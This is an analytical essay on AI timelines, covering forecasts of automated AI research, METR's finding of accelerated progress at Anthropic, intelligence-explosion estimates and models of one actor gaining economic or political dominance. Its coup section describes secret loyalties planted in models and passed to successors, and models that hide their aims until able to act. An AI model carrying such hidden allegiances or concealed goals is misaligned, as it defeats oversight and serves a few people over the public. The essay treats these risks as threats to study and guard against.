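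Surveys of Anthropic's employees probably err in the other direction. Their average estimate of uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus 1 grew 12-fold, doubling every two months. Kokotajlo lengthened this doubling time to about 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was well above the long-term trend, and then to five months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that Anthropic's staff survey was weak evidence because of the small sample, the framing of the questions and the difficulty people have in judging their own speed-up.

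Still, AC arrives well before the end of 2032 in every case in the table. For it to arrive later, the doubling time would have to be about 18 months if uplift starts at 2, or nearly nine months if it starts at 1.04. The calculation assumes steady exponential growth, which a shortage of chips or money could interrupt.

### How the forecasts moved up to August 2026

When Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, they thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AGI, but their median dates were later. Kokotajlo's median for the start of rapid self-improvement moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing it, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Co-author Eli Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting.

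The dates then moved later, before moving earlier again. The table gives each author's median, with the milestone in brackets because it isn't always the same.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 (rapid self-improvement) | 2030 (superhuman coder, slightly stronger than AC) |
| December 2025 | Late 2029 (AC) | 2032 (AC) |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 (AC) | Mid-2030 (AC) |
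| August 2026 | End of 2028 (SAR) | Little changed |
| November 2026 | 2027 (SAR) | 2027 (SAR) |

In 2025, the forecast dates moved back mostly because of a new model. Its date for full coding automation was three to five years later, largely because the forecasters had become less confident that AI would speed up research much before it could do all the coding. New evidence brought the dates forward again in 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) also gives a little weight to researchers at AI companies, who kept saying that automated research was coming sooner than the forecasters thought.

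Brendan Halstead published a first forecast in August. The model gave a 70% chance of AC by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, but Halstead found this overconfident and reduced the figures to 60% and 80%. A straight line between the reduced figures gives roughly 70% by the end of 2032. The chance of a SAR by then would be lower, since it comes after AC. All the August forecasts assume AI progresses as fast as technically feasible.

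Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared events with their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised this to about 75% in July. Their August update put it at 70% to 90%, depending on which measures they included and how they averaged them. If progress continued at 75% of the predicted pace, AC would arrive in mid-2027, while Kokotajlo thought 60% would mean early 2028. Among the measures whose lag they explained, the speed-up of AI research by AI was furthest behind schedule, partly because they had lowered their estimate of how large it was when the scenario began.

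### METR's assessment of Anthropic

New evidence on that speed-up came in November, after METR staff had spent 12 August to 29 October at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on its own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

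The result depends on how METR analysed the data. Other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that the scores might understate how good Anthropic's earlier models were, or that Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than others do. Most of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers. As Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the speed-up might differ for messier work.

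METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, though it thought other causes had probably mattered in late 2025. If AI caused 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9, the AI-driven speed-up is about 1.7 times, the figure Lifland and colleagues use.

AI's large contribution seems to be recent. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, but attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Anthropic said the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview were "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance", according to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. One calculation by Lifland and colleagues put the AI-driven speed-up at only 1.2 times in May. If so, most of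 the change happened within six months, which is a short time to base a trend on.

In the AI 2027 scenario, AI makes software progress 1.5 times as fast by early 2026. The real speed-up was probably behind that schedule in the spring, but Lifland and colleagues calculate that it was five months ahead by November.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, so outsiders cannot check it. METR saw that evidence and took no payment from Anthropic. But it says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so the 80% figure is an informed guess.

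Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The threshold is met when overall progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment of Anthropic, thinks the company has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold by mid-July, though it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

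### How much faster researchers must be working

If AI has doubled the pace of overall progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more, because their work is only one of the inputs. Training compute also drives overall ability, so Cotra estimates that if compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 times because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

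Software progress in turn needs both research labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, a standard economic formula gives

rate of software progress ∝ √(research labour × experiment compute)

If the compute for experiments stays the same, making progress 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra settles on about 10 times as much. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times.

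The close match depends on assuming that labour and experiment compute matter equally. If labour had half the weight of experiment compute, the same speed-up would take 8 to 27 times as much labour, even before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. In that case, either the staff would be underestimating how much AI helps them, which would be unusual, or AI would be responsible for less of the acceleration than METR thinks.

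With an uplift of 10, Kokotajlo's August calculation would put AC around April 2027, a year earlier than before, because the remaining growth is only a factor of 19 ÷ 9, or a little over one doubling. This substitution is rough because Cotra's figure covers all research work, and the uplift for coding alone is probably higher.

### The November forecasts

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to turn METR's findings and Anthropic's other data into a date for a SAR.

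| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research work AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model, if AI can keep accelerating without more chips | Some time in 2027 |
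| AI Futures Model, using only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The agreement between these methods is less impressive than it looks, because most rely on data from Anthropic and several start from the same METR estimate. If Anthropic's index exaggerates the company's progress, most of the dates are too early. The February 2027 date is the weakest, because its method keeps only simulations that the model's developers had considered very unlikely. In August, even the version of the model with Kokotajlo's inputs gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. The developers investigated why the model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion. Also using the 1.2-fold speed-up for May makes the forecast later.

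Some of the methods also omit factors that would make the date earlier. For example, the straight-line extension of research taste assumes that AI will not speed up progress any further.

Overall, the forecasters think a SAR will probably arrive in 2027, and they give a TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. The gap between a good AI researcher and a SAR could still be large. In early results from P-Zero Research, which the project cited in August, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste on tasks with checkable answers. But the forecasters estimate that the best researchers' taste is about four times as valuable as the median researcher's, and a SAR has to match the best.

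### Google DeepMind's figures

By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly sped up its AI progress over the same period, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal index of model ability had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but Google attributed this to more compute and organisational investment. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

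The 88% is compatible with a large speed-up, since an engineer who gives an AI one instruction may count the same as one who writes half the code. It is better evidence that Google was still some way from an AC, which could make nearly all of Google's changes without people. The steady index conflicts more directly with METR's findings. Anthropic may have been better at using AI for research, in which case the first company to automate research could have a head start over Google. Or the two companies' indexes may measure different abilities. METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers fits either explanation.

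In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement (AI that helps to build its successors) a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). His emphasis differs from the October report's, perhaps because the situation has changed since then or because he was using the term loosely. His remark is weaker evidence than the company's measurements, but it makes Google a less clear counterexample to Anthropic.

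### Other forecasters and the developers' own dates

METR's assessment surprised other forecasters too. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. It also quotes an extrapolation by Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of the year.

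Mowshowitz is a little more cautious. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but says that without a slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh now expects superintelligence by 2030.

The longest timelines come from people who doubt that benchmarks measure what matters. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* contrasts Lifland, whose median for AGI was then around 2031, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is decades away. Forecasters can expect the same benchmark scores and still disagree about how close those scores bring AI to replacing people. METR's assessment does little to settle this disagreement. Most of its published evidence comes from well-specified tasks, so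 a forecaster who thinks the hard part of research lies outside such tasks has less reason to move their forecast to 2027.

Older surveys gave much later dates. In 2023, the median forecast for AGI among AI academics was 2047 or 2116, depending on how AGI was defined. By late 2025, combined forecasts from Metaculus and Manifold put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 50%. These forecasts are for AI that can do far more than research, so a SAR could come earlier.

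*Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction, how likely AI progress was to become more than three times as fast if AI matched top human researchers on various research tasks by 2027. By METR's central estimate, Anthropic was already nearly halfway from the old pace to three times that pace in October 2026.

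AI developers' forecasts have been among the earliest. By April 2025 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, and by the end of that year people at OpenAI and Anthropic were naming 2027 and 2028. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also set goals of an AI "research intern" by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

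The first goal is now due, but it is hard to tell whether it has been met because there is no agreed test for what counts as an AI intern. If Cotra is right about the uplift at Anthropic, AI at one of OpenAI's rivals was already contributing far more than an intern would. The March 2028 goal is much clearer because it is close to the definition of a SAR. That date is a few months later than the AI Futures Project now expects a SAR, and about two months before the date when, according to Kokotajlo's August calculation, AI would take over just the coding.

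## Whether the first to automate AI research would pull away from its rivals

The first company to automate AI research would gain control over others only if its lead grew, or at least lasted long enough for it to do something its rivals could not undo. Published estimates give roughly a 50% chance that automated research would set off a self-sustaining acceleration. Even if it did, a rival that automated its research a few weeks later might never fall far behind.

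In late 2026 Anthropic looked slightly better placed than its rivals to automate AI research first. Whether the first company to do so would pull away depends more on how quickly AI software gets harder to improve, and on how much of the leader's progress stays secret, than on this early lead.

### How AI research could feed on itself

If AI systems that do AI research keep improving their own software faster and faster without any new chips, they cause a software intelligence explosion. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill) describes this as the classic case among three possible feedback loops. Improvements in hardware feed back much more slowly because new chips and data centres take years to build (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*). The software loop also matters most for one company's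 lead, because a company can run it inside its own data centres, while a loop through chips involves manufacturers who also sell to its rivals.

Whether the software loop can outpace the growing difficulty of finding improvements depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles.

Suppose r is 2. Doubling the total research effort makes software four times as efficient, so the same chips can run four times as many AI researchers. The next doubling takes twice as much work as the last, but four times as many researchers finish it in half the time. If r is 0.5, there are only about 1.4 times as many researchers to do twice the work, so progress slows. If r is exactly 1, the number of researchers doubles along with the work, so each doubling takes as long as the last.

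The time that each doubling of software efficiency takes follows from this:

time for a doubling = time for the previous doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes one month.

| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the one before | Doublings in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times as long | 3.7 |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 5.5 |
| 1 | The same | 12 |
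| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | Unlimited after about 9 months |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | Unlimited after about 3.5 months |

The formula produces the "unlimited" result, but real progress would run into some physical limit. The formula also leaves out that researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. Accounting for this would bring all the rows closer to the one for r = 1.

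### Estimates of r

The best-known estimates of r come from Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, published by Forethought. Their simplest calculation covers computer algorithms in general. The typical algorithm became about 28% more efficient each year, while the number of people working in computing grew by about 7% a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of 4, though they warn against relying on it. Epoch AI's more careful analysis of image recognition gives 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Central estimates for other kinds of software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

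Eth and Davidson raise these figures to a best guess of 1 to 4, to allow for improvements that efficiency measures miss, such as better fine-tuning and new abilities. But researchers made all this progress while their supply of chips was growing fast, so Eth and Davidson cut the estimate to between 0.5 and 2 for a world in which that supply stays fixed.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates r for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models. Its central estimates, which Chan and colleagues use, are between 1.2 and 1.9, but its ranges include values below 1. Ho and Whitfill say the available measures of research effort and its results are very imperfect.

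A single value of r may also mislead, because it treats research as a quantity of labour, as if enough weak researchers could always replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that by this logic some number of first-year computer-science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore estimates two separate returns. One measures how fast AI gets cheaper to run on research tasks it can already do, and the other measures how fast it learns to do the remaining tasks. Both have to exceed 1 for an intelligence explosion.

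| Estimate | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson, chips growing as in the past | – | 1–4 |
| Eth and Davidson, chips fixed | – | 0.5–2 |
| Ho and Whitfill, three areas of AI | 1.2–1.9 | Extends below 1 |
| Tadepalli, cheaper AI researchers | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Tadepalli, more capable AI researchers | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 |

An explosion occurred in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. The result depended mainly on how fast AI software is becoming more efficient, and existing estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The model leaves out the chips needed for experiments and training, so 49% is too high if there are too few chips for either.

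### Whether the acceleration has started

The feedback loop was probably still too weak to sustain itself in the first half of 2026. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use Epoch AI's index to calculate how strong it would have to be. By their figures, doubling the efficiency of AI software raises a model's score on the index by about 4.5 points. The loop sustains itself if each point increases research effort by about 15%, so that 4.5 points double it.

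Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than the model Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI coding tools gave engineers little or no measurable speed-up. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold speed-up, which is probably an overestimate. Spread over the 16 points, that is a compound increase of 9% per point.

Figures from the autumn come closer to 15%. Cotra estimates that the speed-up at Anthropic rose from 4 to 10. If that happened over the 8 points between Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 5.5, the speed-up grew 12% per point. If Anthropic's staff were already using Fable 5.2, which scored another 5 points higher, it grew only 7% per point. Both figures somewhat overstate the feedback, because faster engineers are only one input to research.

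Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is getting stronger, but they also describe how it could fade. AI might speed up only some kinds of improvement. For example, if the code that runs a model on its chips already achieves half the possible efficiency, AI can at most double that efficiency. Progress would then come in a burst that ends once the easy improvements have been made.

### How fast and how far

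If an explosion did happen, Eth and Davidson think the efficiency of AI software might soon double every few days, compared with every few months in early 2025. Chan and colleagues describe a slower start, in which AI progress would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half of full automation if r is between 1.2 and 1.9 and there is no other bottleneck.

How far software could improve is even less certain. Eth and Davidson compare AI with the human brain, which by common estimates performs about 10^24 operations between birth and the age of 30. Developers were already using nearly 10^26 to train their largest models in early 2025. Software would therefore have to become about 100 times as efficient just to learn with as few operations as a person does, and models trained with more compute would leave even more room for improvement.

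The brain may not be the limit either. For *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden asked various people to guess how far software could improve beyond it. Replying to a critic, one of the two researchers called the results "especially speculative" and accepted that the real uncertainty was much larger than in their simulations. A wider range of uncertainty would make a very dramatic explosion more likely.

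### A four-month lead at ten times the speed

Suppose one developer automates its research four months before its nearest rival, and its research then runs ten times as fast. By the time the rival automates, the leader has made as much progress as it would have made in 40 months at the ordinary pace. If the rival then follows the same path, the leader stays four months ahead by the calendar, but the gap in ability has grown from four months of ordinary progress to 40.

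From then on, the gap equals the progress the leader made in the previous four months. The table shows this gap in months of ordinary progress.

| Months since the leader automated | Pace stays at 10 times | Pace doubles every four months | Pace halves every four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 8 | 40 | 80 | 20 |
| 12 | 40 | 160 | 10 |

If r is above 1, the pace rises, and the resulting explosion would keep widening the gap in ability even if the rival fell no further behind in time. If r is below 1, diminishing returns slow the pace, and the rival would catch up in ability without ever moving faster than the leader had at the same stage.

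A large gap can open without an explosion. In one of Eth and Davidson's examples, AI capacity at first doubles every three days, but r is 0.9, so progress slows from the start. A rival four months behind would trail by about 19 doublings when it automated its own research, by five at the end of the leader's first year, and by two a year later. Measured at the recent pace of about six doublings a year, the gap would shrink from three years of progress to four or five months. The leader would therefore have to use its advantage quickly.

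These examples probably exaggerate the gap, because they assume automation happens all at once. A developer close to full automation would already be getting a lot of help from AI. If the rival's research was running at four times normal speed when the leader automated, the rival would make its last four months' worth of progress in one month. The leader would gain only ten months' worth of progress in that time. Several developers could therefore automate within weeks of each other, even if their models had been months apart.

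### Scarce chips and long training runs

A tenfold speed-up may not be possible if there are too few chips for experiments. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, while such companies employ thousands of people. If labour and compute for experiments matter equally, a thousand times as much labour with the same compute makes progress about 32 times as fast. If every new idea needs its own large experiment, the extra labour barely speeds up progress.

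The evidence does not settle whether the first to automate AI research would pull away from its rivals. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) found in its main model that labour could readily replace compute. When the model allowed for the growing size of the experiments needed at the frontier, labour could hardly replace compute.

Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the compute experiments need, and that researchers can learn a lot from small experiments. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. Automated researchers could also find bugs before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the result is clear, and concentrate on methods that need few chips. But each larger generation of hardware gave past researchers new and easy improvements to find,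 and this would end if the supply of chips stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training efficiency has grown by a factor of 2.5 each year at the largest scale but only 1.5 at small scale, which suggests that some of the progress depended on growing compute.

If a shortage of compute for experiments is what most slows AI research, having more chips could matter more than automating first. Google could then overtake a developer that had automated a few months earlier by taking back the chips it leases out.

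Training runs are another possible brake, since the longest take three months or more. A developer with a four-month lead might finish only one new model before its rival automated. Eth and Davidson answer that developers could use part of each gain in efficiency to shorten the next run. If the first run takes two months and each later one takes 75% as long as the one before, any number of runs fits into eight months:

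2 ÷ (1 − 0.75) = 8

If each run takes 90% as long as the one before, the total is 20 months. They conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion without preventing it. But the delay affects the size of a lead. Even in the eight-month case, after four months the leader would have finished two runs and be partway through a third.

### What rivals could learn from the leader

A rival can acquire some of the leader's discoveries without repeating the research. Researchers change jobs, companies publish some of their methods, spies steal others, and developers can train their models on a stronger model's answers. Chan and colleagues say this spread of technology could help preserve checks on power even during an intelligence explosion.

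Automation would close some of the channels through which rivals learn a company's methods. A company whose AI does the research needs to share those methods with fewer people, so rivals would have fewer employees to hire and spies would have fewer to recruit. If progress accelerated quickly, most of what rivals did learn would soon be out of date.

The leader could also stop selling its best model so that rivals could not copy its answers, but it would lose revenue it needs for chips. It might accept the loss for a few months if it expected the research to be worth more, but its investors and landlords might not wait years.

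Theft of the model could end a lead in a day. The thief would have the same automated researchers as the leader, but could run only as many as its chips allowed. An American rival with similar compute would therefore catch up, while a Chinese developer would still be at a disadvantage because it has fewer chips.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) simulates a leader at the threshold of self-sustaining progress and two rivals below it. It compares closed laboratories, which share little, with arrangements in which improvements spread between them. In the simulation, these spillovers can change both when an acceleration happens and who takes part in it. The numbers used are illustrative, so they can't establish how much spillover would be enough to keep the rivals competitive.

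### Is AI a natural monopoly?

In a related argument about ordinary competition, the legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue that AI has the features of a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two. Training a leading model is very expensive while answering each question is cheap, so a second company has trouble recovering its costs. A company with more users also collects more data, which improves its models and attracts still more users.

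In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, a *Minnesota Law Review* essay, Goldstein and Salib (2026) reply that being second is cheap. Each step up in ability multiplies the compute needed, so a developer that aims slightly lower saves a lot of money. Software also keeps getting more efficient. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls to between a tenth and a third of its previous level each year. By those estimates, a company that waits six months needs 42% to 68% less compute.

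Goldstein and Salib also think users' data now matters less, because developers increasingly improve their models by having them practise on problems in virtual environments where a program can check the answers. The company with the best environments has the advantage, and it doesn't need the most customers to build them. They warn against regulating the industry as a monopoly too soon, because the hope of some market power encourages companies to innovate.

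The record supports the essay's view, since rivals have usually matched each new model within months. But the argument depends on that delay staying harmless. If the leader's research runs ten times as fast as it does now, a six-month delay amounts to five years of progress at the present pace. Training also costs followers less partly because ideas spread, and a leader with automated researchers could keep its best ideas to itself. Those researchers could also build the virtual environments. The essay therefore gives good reason to doubt that one company will corner the AI market at the present pace, but weaker reason to expect rivals to keep up during an intelligence explosion.

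Market competition would not necessarily prevent dangerous control either. Goldstein and Salib describe one possible future in which AI companies have no monopoly power and very thin profit margins, yet are still immensely powerful.

### From a lead to control by a few people

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) explains how a small group inside a leading company or government could turn an advantage in AI into political control. It concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. It estimates that one project could run one billion to ten billion copies of such AI by 2030 if each copy needed no more computing power than a human brain.

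Exclusive access is the danger most closely tied to a lead. A chief executive or senior official might reserve the best system for a few people, citing security. They could have it design weapons without involving employees who might raise the alarm, or have it hack into robots the army already uses. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept other units from intervening, so this group might not need to defeat the whole army.

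Secret loyalties would take longer to have an effect. An executive could order AI researchers to build a hidden allegiance into the next generation of models, which would pass it on to their successors until it reached systems that the government or the armed forces relied on. Researchers have already built demonstration models that hide their aims until they have a chance to act on them. Inspectors would find such loyalties harder to detect if the company's technology was far ahead of their own.

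A head of state could also replace soldiers and officials with AI that obeys only one person. Forethought imagines an army that buys robots in a hurry during an international crisis. The makers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority. This route does not require a lead over rival developers, because a government could buy the AI from any of them, but governments would have to hand over much of the work people do now.

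Forethought considers the risk of a coup significantly higher if only one project is building the most advanced AI, but still serious if there are several. A coup depends on the plotters having better AI than the people who would stop them, and courts, legislators and most officials get access to a new model later than the company's own staff do. If AI progress were ten times faster than normal, a delay of three and a half months, like the public's with Mythos Preview, would equal almost three years of progress at the normal pace. A company could therefore be level with its closest rival and still be far ahead of its overseers.

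For this reason, Forethought recommends that developers share their best systems with several independent bodies and let outsiders check models for hidden loyalties. It also wants governments to buy military AI from more than one supplier. A second developer with an equally good model would be a safeguard only if it let those bodies use the model. Otherwise, two companies could attempt the same thing.

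### Published probabilities

The forecasts below cover the chance of an intelligence explosion and how fast AI might improve, but not the chance that one project would gain a decisive lead.

| Source | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Software intelligence explosion, if chips stay fixed after automation and people don't prevent it | 30–60% |
| Tadepalli | Software intelligence explosion, share of simulations | 49% |
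| Lifland, for the AI Futures Project | From fully automated coding to superintelligence in under a year | 30% |
| Lifland, for the AI Futures Project | From fully automated coding to superintelligence in under three years | 60% |
| Superforecasters, quoted by Cunningham and colleagues | Threefold acceleration in the growth of effective compute by 2029 | 8% |
| AI experts, quoted by Cunningham and colleagues | Threefold acceleration in the growth of effective compute by 2029 | 20% |

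The last two figures are medians from August 2025, more than a year before METR found that progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled in speed. Lifland's figures date from December 2025. Lifland raised them from the 26% and 43% his model produced, mainly because the model left out the automation of chip-making and the possibility of shifting to research that needs fewer experiments. Eth and Davidson hesitated to publish a number because they feared readers would take it too seriously.

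A decisive lead through an explosion would also require rivals to stay well behind and governments not to intervene. Suppose a reader gives a 50% chance to an explosion, a one-in-three chance to no rival following within weeks, and a 50% chance to neither leaks nor governments ending the lead. The chance of a decisive lead is then about 8%. The second and third numbers are only examples, since nobody has published good estimates. The total should be somewhat higher, because a burst of progress that later slows could also open a gap large enough to exploit.

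## How soon AI could give one actor economic dominance or independence from human labour

The main studies of economic dominance through AI do not predict that any actor will achieve it by the end of 2032. In the most detailed model, extreme dominance takes about ten years on average, even when AI improves itself. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each earned less than 0.1% of world output. An economy that can run without human labour also looks distant, but a ruler could become able to do without human soldiers and police sooner.

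### How to measure the two thresholds

The natural measure of economic dominance is the share of world output that an actor directs through AI. No statistical office publishes this share, so analysts use a country's total output or a company's revenue instead.

Independence from human labour is harder to measure because it can take two forms. Machines might do all the work, or people might still do some of it but be unable to stop anything by refusing to do it. 80,000 Hours notes that it takes 1.5 million people just to run Amazon. A government with loyal automated police might not need those people's consent, even if it still needed their work.

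Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, define one measurable kind of independence, which they call "automation breakaway". It begins when

savings from capital income + savings from AI's income ≥ investment needed to keep automating

Suppose an economy produces 100, of which workers earn 60, owners of ordinary capital earn 30 and owners of AI earn 10. If both groups of owners save 40% of their income, they save 16 in total, so they need 4 from workers' savings to fund further automation that costs 20. If AI's income rises to 20 and wages fall to 50, the owners save 20 and can pay for the automation themselves, although workers still earn half of all income. Edhan and Hellman don't say when this might happen, and their condition covers only money. Owners could meet it while still needing millions of people to drive lorries and repair power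 lines.

### RAND's model of a lasting lead

In Sytsma's model, the leader's advantages in technology, deployment and hardware, along with ordinary capital such as buildings and machines, determine the gap in income per person.

Suppose the leader's technology makes each worker, human or AI, twice as productive as the follower's, and its wider use of AI gives it twice as much effective labour per person. If investment responds at once, the leader's income per person is four times the follower's. If investment is slow, the ratio starts at about 2.6 and rises towards four as the leader adds buildings and machines.

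The leader begins with a head start of between three months and two years, which then fades. Its lead can outlast the head start through the loop between deployment and better technology described at the beginning, but that loop needs plentiful chips. When chips are scarce, the leader can't deploy all the AI it wants, but it can spend its higher income on more hardware than the follower can afford. With fast investment, the lead then feeds on itself if

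β × μ > λx × (λh − μ)

As before, β is how strongly deployment improves technology, and λx is the rate at which technology spreads to the follower. λh is the rate at which the hardware gap closes by itself, and μ is how strongly extra income speeds up hardware investment. Sytsma chose the range for μ to match yearly spending on AI hardware of 0.3% to 10% of output. The table shows how large β has to be if λx is 0.15 and λh is 0.20.

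| Yearly spending on AI hardware, share of output | β needed for a lasting lead |
|---|---|
| 0.3% | 9.85 |
| 3% | 0.85 |
| 5% | 0.45 |
| 10% | 0.15 |

Sytsma caps β at 1, so the loop can't start when spending is 0.3% of output, roughly the share the world spent on cloud infrastructure in 2025. Patel puts AI investment in 2026 at slightly over $1 trillion, mostly by American companies, which is about 3% of American output. The spending condition is therefore no longer far-fetched for the United States, but nobody knows whether β is close to 0.85.

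Because most of these quantities are unknown, Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The economies converged in about 20% of the simulations. In the rest, the gap kept widening, though often very slowly. In simulations where the leader had not become 100 times as rich as the follower after 20 years, it was on average only about 30% richer. The next table shows how often the leader became 100 times as rich.

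| Head start | Fast investment | Slow investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% |

Making the head start eight times as long adds less than 20 percentage points to the chance of a 100-fold wealth gap. That chance depends far more on whether a technology lead grows or shrinks by itself. Sytsma draws the lead's growth rate from a range in which every value is equally likely, from −0.30, where the lead fades quickly, to +0.50, where better AI builds better AI, as in a software intelligence explosion. About 2,500 of the 4,000 simulations should therefore have had a positive rate. The leader became 100 times as rich in 1,942 of those, or 78%, but in only 82 of the other 1,500, or about 5%. A reader who gives an explosion a 20% chance would therefore put the chance of a 100-fold gap at about 20%, compared with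 51% across all the simulations.

The top of the range is a rough guess. Sytsma starts from Eth and Davidson's work on automated AI research and assumes that automation makes software progress four times as fast, that half of software progress matters for the wider economy, and that a quarter of the resulting lead remains after leaks and imitation. If only a tenth remained, the top of the range would be about 0.2.

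With an explosion, the leader took about ten years on average to become 100 times as rich as the follower, which would be 2037 if the process began in 2027. Without one, it took longer. Sytsma also tested a policy in which the follower resists by restricting the leader's chips and slowing its research once the leader is five times as rich. The strongest version prevented 93% of the 100-fold gaps without an explosion, but only 12% with one.

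The gap is in income per person, so a small country could have 100 times the income per person of its rivals and still produce little of the world's output. Sytsma also treats each economy as a single unit. If rival companies owned the leading economy's AI, that country could dominate the world economy without any one company or government doing so.

### One country outgrowing the rest

To show how a leader with more than half of world output could outgrow everyone else by ending trade, Davidson's essay for Forethought uses this formula for each side's growth:

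output after time t = Y ÷ (1 − k × Y × t)

Y is an economy's starting output, and k, which is the same for both sides, sets the pace of growth. The table starts with the leader at 60% of world output.

| Leader's growth since the start | Everyone else's growth | Leader's share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 60% |
| 2-fold | 1.5-fold | 67% |
| 4-fold | 2-fold | 75% |
| 10-fold | 2.5-fold | 86% |
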